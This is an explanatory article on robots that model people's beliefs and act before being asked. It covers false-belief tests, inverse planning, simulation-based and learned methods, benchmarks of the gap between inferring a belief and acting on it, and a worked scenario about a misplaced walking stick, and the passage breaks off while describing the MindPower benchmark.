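# Robots that model people's minds: judging how physical actions affect people and acting before being asked

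## What it means for a robot to model minds and act before being asked

Theory of mind is the ability to explain and predict behaviour by attributing beliefs, desires and intentions to others. A driver uses it when slowing down for a pedestrian who does not seem to have noticed the car, and a waiter uses it when bringing a second spoon before the diners ask. Since the early 2000s, roboticists have tried to build something like it into robots that share rooms with people. One reason is that a robot that can work out what someone wants needs fewer orders. Another is that people are often wrong about their surroundings, and they don't ask for help with problems they don't know they have. A robot that noticed the mistake could take pre-emptive action, meaning that it acts without a request because of something it predicts will happen.

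### The false-belief test

Psychologists studied theory of mind first in primates and then in children. *Beyond Theory of Mind in Robotics* (Jung, 2026) treats Wimmer and Perner's 1983 experiment as the milestone. In the experiment, a child watches one character put an object somewhere and leave. A second character then moves the object, and the experimenter asks the child where the first character will look for it on returning.

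The right answer is the old place. To give it, the child has to distinguish where the object is from where the absent character thinks it is. The test needs a false belief because, if nobody had moved the object, a child with no idea that minds can differ would still pass by reporting where the object is. Children begin to show theory of mind at around three or four, according to *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* (Cuzzolin, 2026).

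Psychologists disagree about how people model other minds. According to "theory-theory", a child builds something like a scientific theory of how minds work and tests it against experience. According to simulation theory, people imagine what they would do in the other person's place, with that person's beliefs and desires. Simulation works to the extent that the two minds are alike, so it is an awkward method for a machine. For example, a robot with a depth camera does not find a dark corridor difficult and has never been afraid of falling. Cuzzolin nonetheless makes self-simulation one of his principles for machines, as the fallback when the machine has no evidence about a person yet.

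Jung quotes a broad definition from Penn and Povinelli under which any system has a theory of mind if it predicts or explains another agent's behaviour by postulating unobservable inner states. The definition does not require feelings or consciousness. It still excludes a lift door that reopens when someone breaks the light beam, because the door responds to people without attributing any inner state to them. Cuzzolin similarly excludes software that extrapolates a walker's path, because it can forecast where the walker will be but cannot explain why. He also complains that the field had never formally defined machine theory of mind before his own attempt. Jung's complaint is that most social understanding does not come from inferring hidden states.

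### Bodies, and the two models that often run them

An embodied agent is an AI system, usually a robot, that perceives a physical place and acts in it. Many current designs divide the work between two models. A vision-language model (VLM) takes text along with images or video and outputs text. A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns images and instructions into robot movements.

Every second or so, or less often, the VLM receives recent camera frames and a prompt containing the task, the rules of the house and notes on earlier events. It outputs a short instruction, such as "pick up the cup by the handle and put it on the tray". The VLA takes that instruction, the latest camera image and the current positions of the robot's joints, and outputs the next fraction of a second of movement. It repeats this with a fresh image many times a second, following the same instruction until the VLM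 supplies a new one. Engineers split the work because a model large enough to reason about what each person knows is usually too slow to keep a gripper steady on a moving object. Some designs pass a string of numbers between the two models instead of words, and others combine both jobs in one network.

The split matters for theory of mind because the robot's inferences about a person sit in the slow half. If the person changes her mind between two of the VLM's answers, the VLA keeps following an instruction that is a second out of date. The fast half can still react to an arm in the way, but it does so without considering what the person wants. This is one argument for the layered safeguards that *Humanoid Factors* (Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues, 2026) recommends for humanoids. Low-level controllers would enforce physical limits, mid-level policies would encode social and ethical rules, and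 high-level planners would reason about risk, so that no single layer has to catch every problem.

### Four grades of pre-emptive action

Pre-emptive actions differ in how much they impose on the person. A robot imposes least when it adjusts its own motion. Liu and colleagues describe a humanoid that is handing plates to someone and holds back the next plate when it recognises that the person is still busy with the previous step. The person does not have to answer or decide anything, and may never notice.

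At the next grade, the robot prepares something for a person. It might open the utility room door when it sees a man coming down the corridor with both arms full of laundry, or set out the scales when someone opens a bread recipe. The robot changes the person's surroundings but doesn't act on the person directly. These changes can still mislead people. A robot that tidies away a pair of glasses can leave their owner with a false belief about where they are, as the second character in the false-belief test does by moving an object while the first is away.

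Offering help, for example by asking "Shall I bring your glasses?", takes some of the person's attention and leaves the decision with her. An offer can also be information. Liu and colleagues summarise a research programme of the US defence agency DARPA in which AI systems advised players in a team exercise. The systems predicted which rooms players would enter and which victims they would rescue, and adapted their prompts to those predictions. A household robot can also make an offer without words, by holding out an object.

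At the last grade, the robot intervenes physically, for example by gripping the elbow of someone who is tipping over or putting its arm between a toddler and a hot pan. It uses force on the person's body or blocks their path, and it may have to do so before they can agree.

These grades rank how much initiative the robot takes, which is not a reliable measure of danger. A robot that only adjusts its own motion can back into somebody, and one that only asks a question can distract a person at the top of the stairs.

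### From a 2002 proposal to foundation models

Jung dates work on theory of mind in robots to Scassellati's 2002 paper "Theory of Mind for a Humanoid Robot", which roboticists generally regard as the first systematic attempt to bring developmental psychologists' models into a machine. Others then applied the idea to gaze and emotion (2005), teamwork between people and robots (2011), and understanding dialogue (2012). By 2018 the journal *Science Robotics* had listed it among the field's grand challenges.

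Later robots used foundation models, which are large models that developers train on vast and varied data and then adapt to many tasks. These models gave robots general knowledge about what people do in places such as kitchens and corridors, which earlier teams had to write in by hand for each setting. Jung cites work from 2024 in which a language model suggests plausible next actions for a robot without explicitly inferring a mental state. In the newest designs, manufacturers are joining vision-language-action models to world models, so that one network both generates an action and predicts the states that will follow, according to the market research firm Counterpoint Research (2026).

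The term "theory of mind" does not yet have a settled meaning in robotics. Liu and colleagues' survey describes *Latent Theory of Mind*, a 2025 method by He and colleagues, as a way to estimate a human's hidden goals and beliefs, while Cuzzolin's survey describes it as a way for several robot arms to cooperate on a task. A robot whose makers advertise theory of mind may therefore model people, other robots, or nothing that a psychologist would recognise, and a good score on a written test of belief is not enough to tell which.

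### How many such robots there are, and where

Counterpoint Research counts more than 22,000 humanoid robots shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, nearly 300% more than in the same months of 2025. For the same half-year, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports counts of 19,100 from Smart Analytics Global and over 30,000 from a Chinese industry alliance that counted only Chinese vendors. Counterpoint counts over 16,000 more in the third quarter, for a nine-month total above 38,000, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026).

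Forecasts of robot shipments need the same care. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) cites a projection of around 82,000 for 2026. By Counterpoint's count, vendors would have to ship about 44,000 in the last quarter to reach that total, nearly three times as many as in the third. Counterpoint's own August forecast of over 50,000 looks much more realistic.

The figures for 2025 disagree too, partly because people count different things. *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026), by the market research firm IDC, gives more than 18,000, while Fortune (2026) reports a figure of more than 13,000 from IDC's competitor Omdia. The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, gives only about 7,000 in *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%*, but it excludes machines under 140 cm and machines for research and entertainment.

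That exclusion removes a large part of the market. IDC found that performances, education, data collection and guided tours accounted for more than 85% of deployments in 2025. According to Counterpoint, entertainment, research and data production still made up over 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026, while guiding and serving the public made up about 19%, manufacturing 13% and warehouses 5%. That leaves roughly 3% at most for everything else, including private homes, unless the entertainment figure includes some home buyers. The growth in the third quarter came mainly from theme parks, shops and other public places. According to Interact Analysis, another research firm, production rose tenfold in 2025, to over 20,000, while real-world use rose by just 10%.

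Current humanoid robot applications often require a human to operate the robot remotely, according to the International Federation of Robotics. The Chinese manufacturer UBTech said in January 2026 that its Walker S2 robot was at most half as efficient as a human worker in factories, according to *UBTech* by the China research institute MERICS.

Most robots that people meet are not humanoids. Companies sold almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, chiefly for moving goods, and almost 34.2 million consumer robots, chiefly for housework. Another 5 million industrial robots work in factories, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. Humanoids that could tidy a home are prototypes, according to Rachman and colleagues, who also quote Jie Tan, a director of robotics at Google DeepMind, as expecting robots in daily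 life within five to ten years. Tan is well placed to know, though his employer has a stake in the answer.

### A walking stick in the hall

So the following scene is some way ahead of the market. The people and all the numbers in it are invented.

An 80-year-old woman shares her home with a two-armed robot on wheels. Every night she leaves her walking stick by the bedroom door. Tonight, while she slept, a visitor moved the stick to the hall, and the robot saw it happen. The visitor is now asleep in the next room. At three in the morning the woman sits up and puts her feet on the floor. The door is four metres away, and at half a metre a second she will reach it in eight seconds. If the robot's vision-language model (VLM) needs two seconds for each answer, the robot has time for four answers before she gets there.

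The robot is in the same position as the child in a false-belief test. The woman is the character who was absent (here, asleep), and the visitor is the one who moved the object. But the child has an easier job, because the child only has to answer a question and the experimenter has made sure the child saw everything relevant. The robot has to notice for itself that there is a question to answer, and it has to assume that the woman was asleep. If she was awake and heard the visitor pick up the stick, she has no false belief and may need no help.

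The robot can stay still. It can tell her where the stick is, which is an offer of information. It can bring the stick, and here the manner decides the grade: leaving it by the door, where she expects it, is preparation, and holding it out to her is an offer. Or it can take her arm, which is physical intervention. Before it does any of these, a good deal has to go right in order:

1. Perceive the scene: who is where, what the visitor carried out, that the woman is getting up.
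2. Infer her mental state: she wants to leave the room, and she believes the stick is by the door.
3. Predict what happens if the robot does nothing: she crosses the room without support, reaches for the stick and finds nothing there.
4. Predict what each available action would do, including how she would react to a voice or a moving machine in the dark.
5. Judge which of those actions are acceptable, to her and to the sleeping visitor.
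6. Decide whether to act, and how.
7. Carry out the action, and watch how she responds.

Liu and colleagues condense most of this into three layers: inference, prediction and intervention. They insist on separating steps 3 and 4 because a robot that predicts only what people will do when left alone cannot compare the effects of speaking and staying silent.

Each step takes the previous step's output as given, so an early error can mislead the robot even if every later step works correctly. Suppose the visitor carried an umbrella into the hall, and in poor light the robot's vision system labelled it as the woman's stick, which is still by the door. The robot infers that she is wrong to think the stick is by the door, predicts that she will reach for it there and not find it, judges that a quiet sentence would be acceptable, and tells her that her stick is in the hall. Her belief was correct,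 but she trusts the robot, walks past the stick and goes out into the dark hall without support.

The chance of error also grows with the number of steps. If p₁ is the chance that the first step is right, and p₂, p₃ and so on are the chances that each later step is right given that all the earlier ones were, then the chance that the whole chain is right is the product p₁ × p₂ × … × p₇. That is about 70% if every step is at 95%, and about 93% if every step is at 99%. A robot acts many times a day, and Rachman and colleagues point out that a machine that behaves as intended 99% of the time still makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 movements.

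The product is too pessimistic an estimate in one respect, since some errors do no harm and a later observation can expose an earlier error. But catching errors this way depends on what each step passes to the next. If the vision system outputs "stick, 80%; umbrella, 20%", the robot has a reason to look at the door again before it speaks. If it outputs only "stick", the uncertainty is lost by step 2 and later steps can't recover it.

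## Inferring what a person believes, wants and is about to do

A robot has to infer what a person believes, wants and is about to do from where she looks, walks and reaches. The methods researchers have tried differ mainly in how much knowledge about minds the designer builds in and how much the robot has to learn from data.

### Inverse planning

A student leaves his office to buy lunch. He can see a Korean food truck, but he walks past it and round a building, where he finds a Lebanese truck. He then goes back to the Korean one. People who watch this tend to conclude that he wanted Mexican food, which a third truck sells on some days, and that he expected to find that truck behind the building.

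The Mexican truck never appears, so a rule like "people want whatever they walk towards" could not produce this conclusion. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, reproduced the conclusion with inverse planning, which means inferring the goals and beliefs that would make the observed behaviour sensible. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) had set out the approach in *Action understanding as inverse planning*.

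An ordinary planner starts from what someone believes and wants, and works out what to do. In inverse planning, the observer runs such a planner for every combination of beliefs and desires that the person might have, and gives most weight to the combinations that would have led to the action he took. As a formula:

Pr(B, D, P, S | A) ∝ Pr(A | B₁, D) × Pr(B₁ | P, B₀) × Pr(P | S) × Pr(B₀, D, S)

Here A is the action, D is what the person wants, P is what he sees, S is the state of the world, and B₀ and B₁ are his beliefs before and after he looked. ∝ means "is proportional to". The observer calculates the right-hand side for every combination and divides each result by the total so that the probabilities add up to one.

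The factors follow the order of events from right to left. Pr(B₀, D, S) is how plausible the combination was before the person did anything. Pr(P | S) is how likely he is to see what he does from where he stands, given the walls in the way. Pr(B₁ | P, B₀) describes how seeing it changes his beliefs. For example, a student who finds a Lebanese truck stops believing that the Mexican one is there. Pr(A | B₁, D) is how likely someone with those beliefs and desires is to take this action, given that walking takes effort.

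People don't always do what is best for them, so Baker and colleagues make the probability of an action proportional to exp(β × its expected utility). If one of two options is better by one unit of utility, someone with β = 2.5 picks it 92% of the time. At β = 0 people choose at random, so an observer can't learn anything about their minds from their actions.

### The walking stick, in numbers

In the walking stick scene (all the numbers are again invented), the robot saw the visitor take the stick into the hall. The woman seemed to be asleep, so the robot starts with a probability of 0.8 that she thinks the stick is still by the door and 0.2 that she was awake and knows the visitor moved it.

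Then she gets up and walks towards the door. The robot estimates the chance of that as 0.9 if she thinks the stick is by the door, and 0.3 if she knows it has gone, since she might then call the visitor or stay in bed. Multiplying these by the earlier probabilities of each belief gives 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 for the mistaken belief and 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 for the correct one. The probability that she thinks the stick is by the door is now 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.06), or about 0.92.

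Most of that certainty came from the prior, which already favored one belief by 4 to 1. Her walk is only three times as likely under that belief as under the other, so it raises the odds to 12 to 1.

Now suppose that the robot was charging in another room and missed the visitor, so it has the same false belief as she does. It assumes that somebody moves the stick one night in fifty, and that on such a night she has the same 0.8 chance of not knowing. When she walks to the door, the robot can be 99.9% sure that she thinks the stick is there, surer than before. But it calculates only a 1.6% chance that she is wrong, so it has no reason to help. To find a false belief, a robot has to compare what the person thinks with its own record of where things are, so the result can only be as accurate as that record.

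If the robot then glances at the door and finds no stick, it knows that the stick has gone but not who took it. She may have left it somewhere else herself. If the robot considers that as likely as not, the chance that she thinks the stick is by the door starts at 0.4 instead of 0.8, and her walk raises it to 0.36 / 0.54, or about two-thirds. Physical clues could help the robot work out who moved the stick. Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger, in *Mental state inference from indirect evidence through Bayesian event reconstruction*, modelled how people infer mental states from traces of behaviour they never saw, as when they see an open door and infer that someone left in a hurry. If the robot found the stick in the hall next to the visitor's shoes, it would have some reason to suspect the visitor.

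### How well inverse planning matches people

Baker and colleagues showed people 73 food-truck animations and asked how much the student wanted each truck and what he had expected to find behind the building. In a second experiment, people could not see the food carts and had to work out their locations from the path of someone who could. The table gives the correlation between people's average judgements and the predictions of four models, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

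| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Positions of unseen carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full inverse planning | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Same, but the person always knows the truth | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Same, but walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Motion cues only, with no mental states | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The second row matters most for false beliefs. A model that cannot separate what the person thinks from what is true made predictions that had no relation to what people said the student believed. This result should be read cautiously, because simple motion cues (last row) did about as well on beliefs as the full model. However, the motion cues had ten weights fitted to the data and did much worse on everything else.

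All these figures measure agreement with human observers. The "student" was a triangle on a screen, so it had no actual beliefs to check the inferences against. A robot in a bedroom has to infer correctly what the woman believes and wants, and people watching her could get that wrong too.

The amount of computation is another problem. Exact planning under uncertainty is intractable in general, and although Baker and colleagues point to approximate methods that handle millions of states, a robot would have to repeat the planning for each combination of beliefs and desires. That takes little computation for two hypotheses about one stick, but it is infeasible for every object in a house, so somebody has to decide in advance which few hypotheses the robot should consider.

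### Simulating the person with the robot's own systems

*An Embodied Cognition Approach to Mindreading Skills for Socially Intelligent Robots* (Breazeal, Gray and Berlin, 2009) describes a robot, Leonardo, that models people's minds by running its own perception, memory and decision systems as if it were in their position.

Leonardo's belief system groups what the sensors detect into objects and remembers them. To model a person, the robot runs a second copy of that system and feeds it only the observations that the person could have made. It works out a cone of vision from the position and direction of her head, drops everything outside the cone or behind an obstacle, and converts the rest to her viewpoint. If someone swaps two snacks while she is out of the room, the robot updates only its own copy. Her copy still has the snacks in their old places, so the robot can represent her false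 belief without a separate mechanism.

To infer the person's goal, the robot maps her arm movement onto its own joints and looks for the closest match among the movements it can make. Each movement belongs to a schema, which links the conditions for an action, the action and its intended result. Here the matching schema is reaching for a lock, so the robot looks at the schemas this could be a step toward, such as opening the box and getting the cookies out. It fills in the details from her beliefs instead of its own, and stops when more than one continuation would fit. Then it switches back to its own beliefs to work out where the cookies are now.

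Breazeal and colleagues tested this with versions of the false-belief task in which the robot, Leonardo, had to help rather than answer a question. In the hardest version, two people try to open the same box. One of them saw the experimenter swap the contents and the other didn't, so they must want different things. Leonardo opened the right box every time, by remote control because its hands were too clumsy to pass food across. When 20 people did the same tasks, 13 to 16 handed over the right food, depending on the task, and up to four handed over the wrong food.

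The experiment shows that a robot with nearly perfect perception can model people's false beliefs using a second, filtered copy of its own memory. Leonardo's perception relied on ten motion-capture cameras that tracked reflective markers on the objects and on people's gloves and headbands to the millimetre, and people don't wear such markers in everyday life. The experiment does not show that Leonardo understood people better than the participants did, since some of them had trouble remembering where everything was, which a computer does not.

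The same filter helps a robot learn what someone means to teach. In a simulation, a teacher put pegs into all the blocks she could see, while a barrier hid from her a blue block that the robot could see. With the filter on, the robot concluded that it should fill every hole, but without it, the robot concluded that it should fill every hole except the one in the blue block.

Leonardo settled on a single goal and gave no probabilities. Breazeal and colleagues wanted to change this for more complex settings. In the bedroom example, Leonardo would conclude that the woman thinks the stick is by the door, without giving a probability such as 0.92. Leonardo also understood only goals it could pursue itself. Winfield's consequence engine belongs to the same broad family, and *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind* contrasts it with Scassellati's theory-based design of 2002.

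### Learning to predict behaviour from images

Inverse planning and simulation both need a designer to define what counts as an object, a goal or a line of sight. In *Visual behavior modelling for robotic theory of mind*, Chen, Vondrick and Lipson (2021) tried to predict a robot's behaviour without these definitions. They programmed a small robot to drive towards green circles, which they called food, and filmed it from above. A neural network received a 64-by-64-pixel image of the beginning of an episode and had to produce an image of how it would end, with the robot's path as a dark smear and the eaten circle gone. They gave the network no labels identifying the robot or marking green as important.

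The predictions were right 98.5% of the time across four kinds of behaviour, excluding the nearly 7% of cases that could not be scored automatically. When several futures were possible, the network often produced a blurred path, which at least reflects the uncertainty.

Chen and colleagues then programmed the robot to go to the nearest food it could see. Sometimes a box hid the nearest food from the robot but not from the overhead camera, so the robot went to food farther away. A network trained only on scenes where nothing hid the nearest food scored 97.3% on similar scenes, but 56.8% on scenes where the box hid it. After training on an equal mix of both, it scored 98.2% and 100%, respectively.

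This test measures whether the network takes account of what the robot can see. They call it a false-belief test, but the robot has no belief, true or false, about the hidden food. The woman's case also depends on something that happened hours ago, which no single picture of her walking to the door contains. The fall to 56.8% is the more useful result for anyone building a household robot. The network did not learn on its own that others may see less than it does, so the training data would have to include the relevant kinds of misunderstanding, and footage of people looking for things that somebody has moved is scarce. The approach suits common, quick movements much better, such as someone crossing the robot's path.

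### Prompting a vision-language model

A robot that already has a vision-language model (VLM) can ask it what a person believes, wants and is about to do. The robot sends the VLM its latest camera frames, its notes on earlier events, and a prompt such as "What does she want, where does she think her stick is, and what will she do in the next ten seconds?" It then passes the VLM's answer to the system that chooses its actions.

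The model has learned a great deal about people from its training data, including that they get up at night to go to the toilet and that many older people don't like walking without their stick. It can therefore suggest explanations without a list of hypotheses or hand-written schemas, including explanations that a designer never thought of.

The drawback is that the VLM doesn't have to calculate its answer. It can write "90% sure" without multiplying a prior by a likelihood, and the figure may not change as it should when the evidence does. The answer also depends on what the notes include. If they contain "stick now in hall" but not "she was asleep at the time", the VLM has no good way to tell whether she knows where the stick is. MindPower and other benchmarks now test how well VLMs handle such questions.

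Designers can also combine prompting with inverse planning. In a system called AutoToM, a language model generates hypotheses about what someone believes and wants, and Bayesian inverse planning then assigns each one a probability. Designers therefore don't have to list the hypotheses themselves, but any hypothesis the language model leaves out still gets zero probability.

### Routines as short programs

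Much of what people do at home can be predicted without inferring what they believe or want. Similarly, a driver who sees someone step onto a crossing can predict the next few seconds without knowing where the pedestrian is going or why. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents ROTE, a system built around this idea.

ROTE gives a language model a record of what someone did and has it write many short Python programs that would have produced the same behaviour. It then scores each program, λ, against the recorded history, h:

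p(λ | h) ∝ p(λ) × p(a₁ | o₁, λ) × p(a₂ | o₂, λ) × …

where aᵢ is what the person did at step i and oᵢ is what the situation was. A program earns 1 − ε for each step it gets right. At a step it gets wrong, the action that the person really took receives only an equal share of ε. With six possible actions and ε = 0.1, for example, a right prediction earns 0.9 and a wrong one 0.02, so a single mistake makes a program 45 times less likely. The search also favours short programs. Finally, ROTE runs the best ones from the present situation and combines their predictions according to their scores.

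For the woman, such a program might be "if she gets up between two and four, she walks to the bathroom and comes back within ten minutes". Every night, it would correctly predict that she is about to walk to the door, regardless of where the stick was.

Jha and colleagues had ten people act out simple routines in a grid-based game and 25 others predict what the players would do next. Overall, ROTE predicted about as accurately as the 25 people did. It was more accurate than they were on some repetitive patterns, such as moving in an L-shape, and less accurate on tasks with a goal, such as moving all the pink blocks into a corner. In a simulated household, ROTE did better than every method it was compared with, but it was predicting the actions of language models rather than people, and it only had to choose among 19 high-level actions.

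ROTE is slow to start because it has to write the programs. After that, it can predict many steps ahead with almost no further computation, whereas systems that prompt a language model have to generate new text for each step. ROTE also did better than AutoToM and direct prompting, but this is weak evidence against prompting because the tests used text descriptions and small language models (8 to 16 billion parameters).

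### Where the inferences break down

Occlusion, where something blocks the view, can make a robot miss what happened or misjudge what the person noticed. Leonardo's cone of vision is a reasonable estimate of what the woman sees in a bright room, but in the dark she may see nothing inside it, and the robot can't use it to work out whether she heard the stick scrape along the floor. Her behaviour can supply some of the missing information. In the second experiment by Baker and colleagues, people worked out where hidden carts were from the path of someone who could see them. Similarly, if a wardrobe blocks the robot's view and the woman reaches beside the door, stops and feels along the wall, the robot can conclude that the stick is not there.

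Each additional person multiplies the robot's work. The robot needs a separate record of what each person saw, as in Leonardo's task with two people. If it considers 24 possible beliefs for one person, as a model of the cart experiment might, it has 13,824 combinations to consider for three people. People also have goals that concern each other. *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) extended inverse planning to cases where one agent is trying to help or obstruct another. The visitor may have moved the stick so that nobody would trip over it, and a robot that saw only someone taking a stick would miss the intention to help.

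A robot can mistake a habit for a goal. If the woman goes to the bathroom at three every night, she walks to the door with probability 0.9 whatever she believes about the stick. Her walk is then no evidence about that belief, so the posterior stays at 0.8. The most doubtful number in the worked example is 0.3, the probability that she walks to the door if she knows where the stick is. The stick is now in the hall, on the other side of that door, so she might well walk that way to fetch it.

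Some behaviour doesn't make sense under any combination of beliefs and desires. Baker and colleagues created 78 animations and left five out of the analysis because no rational agent would have moved that way. A robot, however, has to interpret people even when they are half asleep, drunk or confused. It can use a lower β for them, so that each action counts for less as evidence. Setting β to 0.5, for example, assumes that a person chooses the better of two options one unit apart only 62% of the time. But someone who takes a strange path may be pursuing an ordinary goal badly or an unusual goal well, and the robot can't tell which from the path alone. This is likely to be the main difficulty with people who have dementia.

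Finally, people have beliefs about other people's beliefs. The visitor may assume that the woman heard everything, and so not mention the stick. She may take the robot's silence to mean that all is well, because she assumes it would have told her if anything had changed. The model in Baker and colleagues' paper covers only one level of belief, since the student has beliefs about trucks but none about anybody's mind. A household robot probably needs at least one more level, because people will draw conclusions from what it doesn't say.

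### Jung's case against decoding minds

Jung thinks that researchers rely too heavily on the idea of watching a person, inferring a hidden state and then responding. He says they assume that the meaning of behaviour comes from hidden states, that people understand each other by inferring those states, and that a passive observer has everything needed to do so. He draws instead on ethnomethodology, which studies the practical methods people use to make their actions understandable to one another.

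On this view, a raised hand that moves from side to side becomes a greeting only when someone responds to it as one. Before that, it has only "meaning potential". Jung wants robots to treat each action partly as a probe, watch how people respond, and repair the exchange when it goes wrong. As evidence that this can work, he points to language models and to self-driving cars that handle traffic by modelling how drivers affect one another. He would keep theory of mind, but he expects robots that rely on it to reach a plateau in the social situations they can handle.

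He seems to be right about a lot of everyday contact. When two people meet in a narrow corridor and both step to the same side, they sort it out by moving, and neither needs to work out what the other is thinking. A robot handing someone a cup should let go when it senses the person taking the weight, and it can do this without knowing what they think.

The stick is different because the woman gets up and walks in the same way whether it is still by the door or was moved to the hall while she slept. Her behaviour changes only when she reaches for it and finds nothing there, which is too late for the robot to help. To act sooner, the robot must keep track of what she missed, separately from its record of where things are. It therefore has to represent, in some form, her false belief about an object she cannot see.

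The representation could be Leonardo's second copy, a line in the notes for a VLM, or an unlabelled pattern inside a neural network. Jha and colleagues suggest that if beliefs are dispositions to act, even a program that predicts a person's actions may amount to an inference about beliefs. So the reply doesn't refute Jung's view of greetings and handovers, but it does identify a class of cases, those that depend on what someone did not witness, where coordination in the moment isn't enough.

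His idea of probes is useful even there, because a probability of 0.92 still leaves an 8% chance that she knows where the stick is. Asking "Are you looking for your stick?" would be a faster way to find out than watching her for longer.

### Choosing a method for the situation

Jung's approach works best for close physical coordination, because the person's next movement corrects the robot within a fraction of a second. Short programs suit stable routines, and learned prediction suits quick, common movements with plenty of footage. When people come and go and things move in their absence, the robot can track what each person believes with little computation by keeping a filtered copy of its memory for each of them. Inverse planning is worth the extra computation when there are few hypotheses and a mistake would be serious, since engineers can check line by line how it calculates a probability.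 Prompting a VLM makes most sense when something unusual happens and the robot needs possible explanations.

In the bedroom, the robot can combine these methods and do most of the computation before the woman wakes. Once the visitor has taken the stick, the robot can update its own memory but not the copy it keeps for her, have the VLM suggest what she might do if she gets up, and work out the 0.9 and the 0.3. When she puts her feet on the floor, it then only has to multiply four numbers and divide. If it did all the work at that point, it might not finish before she reached the door.

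## Testing whether the inference is good enough to act on

A robot could correctly infer that the woman thinks her stick is by the door, and still wrongly predict that she will walk into the hall to fetch it. Many tests of theory of mind in AI would miss this error because they only check whether a model can identify what someone believes. Tests that also check whether the model can use that belief often show that it is much worse at using the belief than at identifying it.

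### Predicting someone and responding to them

In *Position* (2024), Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to them. When testing people, testers usually assume that someone who predicts well will also use the prediction. Riemer and colleagues argue that testers can't assume this of language models, and that most theory-of-mind benchmarks are "broken" because they measure only the literal kind. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the same problem the "knowing-doing gap".

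Their simplest experiment is a hundred rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that always makes the same move. They measure literal theory of mind by how many of the opponent's moves the model predicts, and functional theory of mind by its regret:

regret per round = [(r₁* − r₁) + (r₂* − r₂) + … + (r_T* − r_T)] / T

Here T is the number of rounds, rₜ is the model's reward in round t, and rₜ* is the reward the best reply would have received. The reward is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, so a player who chooses at random has an average regret of 1.

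Llama 2 70B predicted 96.8% of the moves correctly, but its regret was 0.97. If it had played the winning reply to each of its own predictions, its regret would have been 0.05. Mixing rock, paper and scissors evenly is a good defence against an unknown opponent, because nobody can exploit it, but it makes no sense against one that always plays rock.

Riemer and colleagues then told a later model, Llama 3 70B, what the opponent's next move would be. Its regret was still 0.24, compared with 0.08 for a simple learning program that started without knowing the payoffs. The model no longer had to predict the opponent's move, so the failure was in choosing a reply. The researchers suspect that it had trouble reasoning over a long record of play.

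A reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had the opposite problem. It predicted only 64% of the moves but had a regret of 0.07, slightly better than the learning program's. Its regret rose to 0.91 against an opponent that reacted to its moves. These are old models playing very simple games, so the results are weak evidence about current systems. But they show that testers have to measure prediction and response separately, because a model can be good at one and poor at the other.

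Riemer and colleagues accept that literal theory of mind can be enough when the AI only supplies insights and a person makes the decision. This exception hardly applies to a robot that acts before being asked, because even if it only tells the woman where her stick is, it has decided by itself to speak.

### From a belief to a prediction

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested the same gap with 1,147 everyday stories. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks up the can in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model has to say whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay for the can or report the mould, and, after being told that she paid, whether that was reasonable. Guessing would be right half the time.

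GPT-5, released in August 2025, correctly answered 98.5% of the questions about knowledge, but only 64.4% of those about behaviour and 40.0% of those about whether the behaviour was reasonable. Among the 21 models, o1-preview did best on behaviour, with 84.1%, and DeepSeek-R1 did best on judgement, with 65.8%. GPT-4o scored 15.3% on judgement, which is so far below chance that it must be making the same mistake repeatedly.

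GPT-4o seems to treat people as if they knew what the reader knows, which is the same error children make when they fail the false-belief test. In another story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep a safe distance and call animal control, although he has no way of knowing about the snake.

In the bedroom example, the knowledge question corresponds to step 2 of the chain (infer her mental state) and the behaviour question to step 3 (predict what happens if the robot does nothing). If GPT-5's rates applied to the robot, the whole chain would be right at most 64.4% of the time, even if every other step were perfect.

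Reminding a model of its own answer about what the person knows helps a lot. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 67.0% to 96.9% on behaviour and from 24.9% to 84.1% on judgement. GPT-4o also improved, but reached only 42.2% on judgement. Telling models to think step by step helped much less, because their reasoning could be long and still leave out what the person knew.

*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) found a similar pattern in three small open models. Llama 3.1 8B scored 99.4% on knowledge and 28.9% on behaviour. A reminder raised the behaviour score to 63.2%, and adding a brief round of training on a related question raised it to 69.7%. Other kinds of help had side effects. Putting a solved example in the prompt instead raised Llama's behaviour score to 66.0% but lowered its judgement score from 26.2% to 14.0%.

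The size of the gap also depends on the test. On another benchmark, OpenToM, Saxena and colleagues found a gap of at most 8.5 points. On DynToM, which covers mental states as they change over time, one model did better on the applied questions than on the explicit ones. Even the same model can get different scores on the same stories. Gu and colleagues report 88.1% and 38.5% for Llama 3.1 8B, while Saxena and colleagues report 99.4% and 28.9%. So a developer has to measure the gap in the robot's own software, with its own prompts, instead of relying on published figures.

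The easiest fix is probably for the robot to ask the VLM what the person believes, then include the answer when it asks what to do. In the bedroom, the two questions would take four of the eight seconds, unless the robot asks the first one while the woman is still asleep.

### MindPower: from watching to acting

A model that correctly predicts that Alice will look for her apple on the table must still decide what to do about it. *MindPower* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested the whole process from inference to action with 590 scenarios in two home simulators. GPT-4o drafted story scripts, five annotators removed the implausible ones, and the team re-enacted the rest with virtual people, including children and a wheelchair user.

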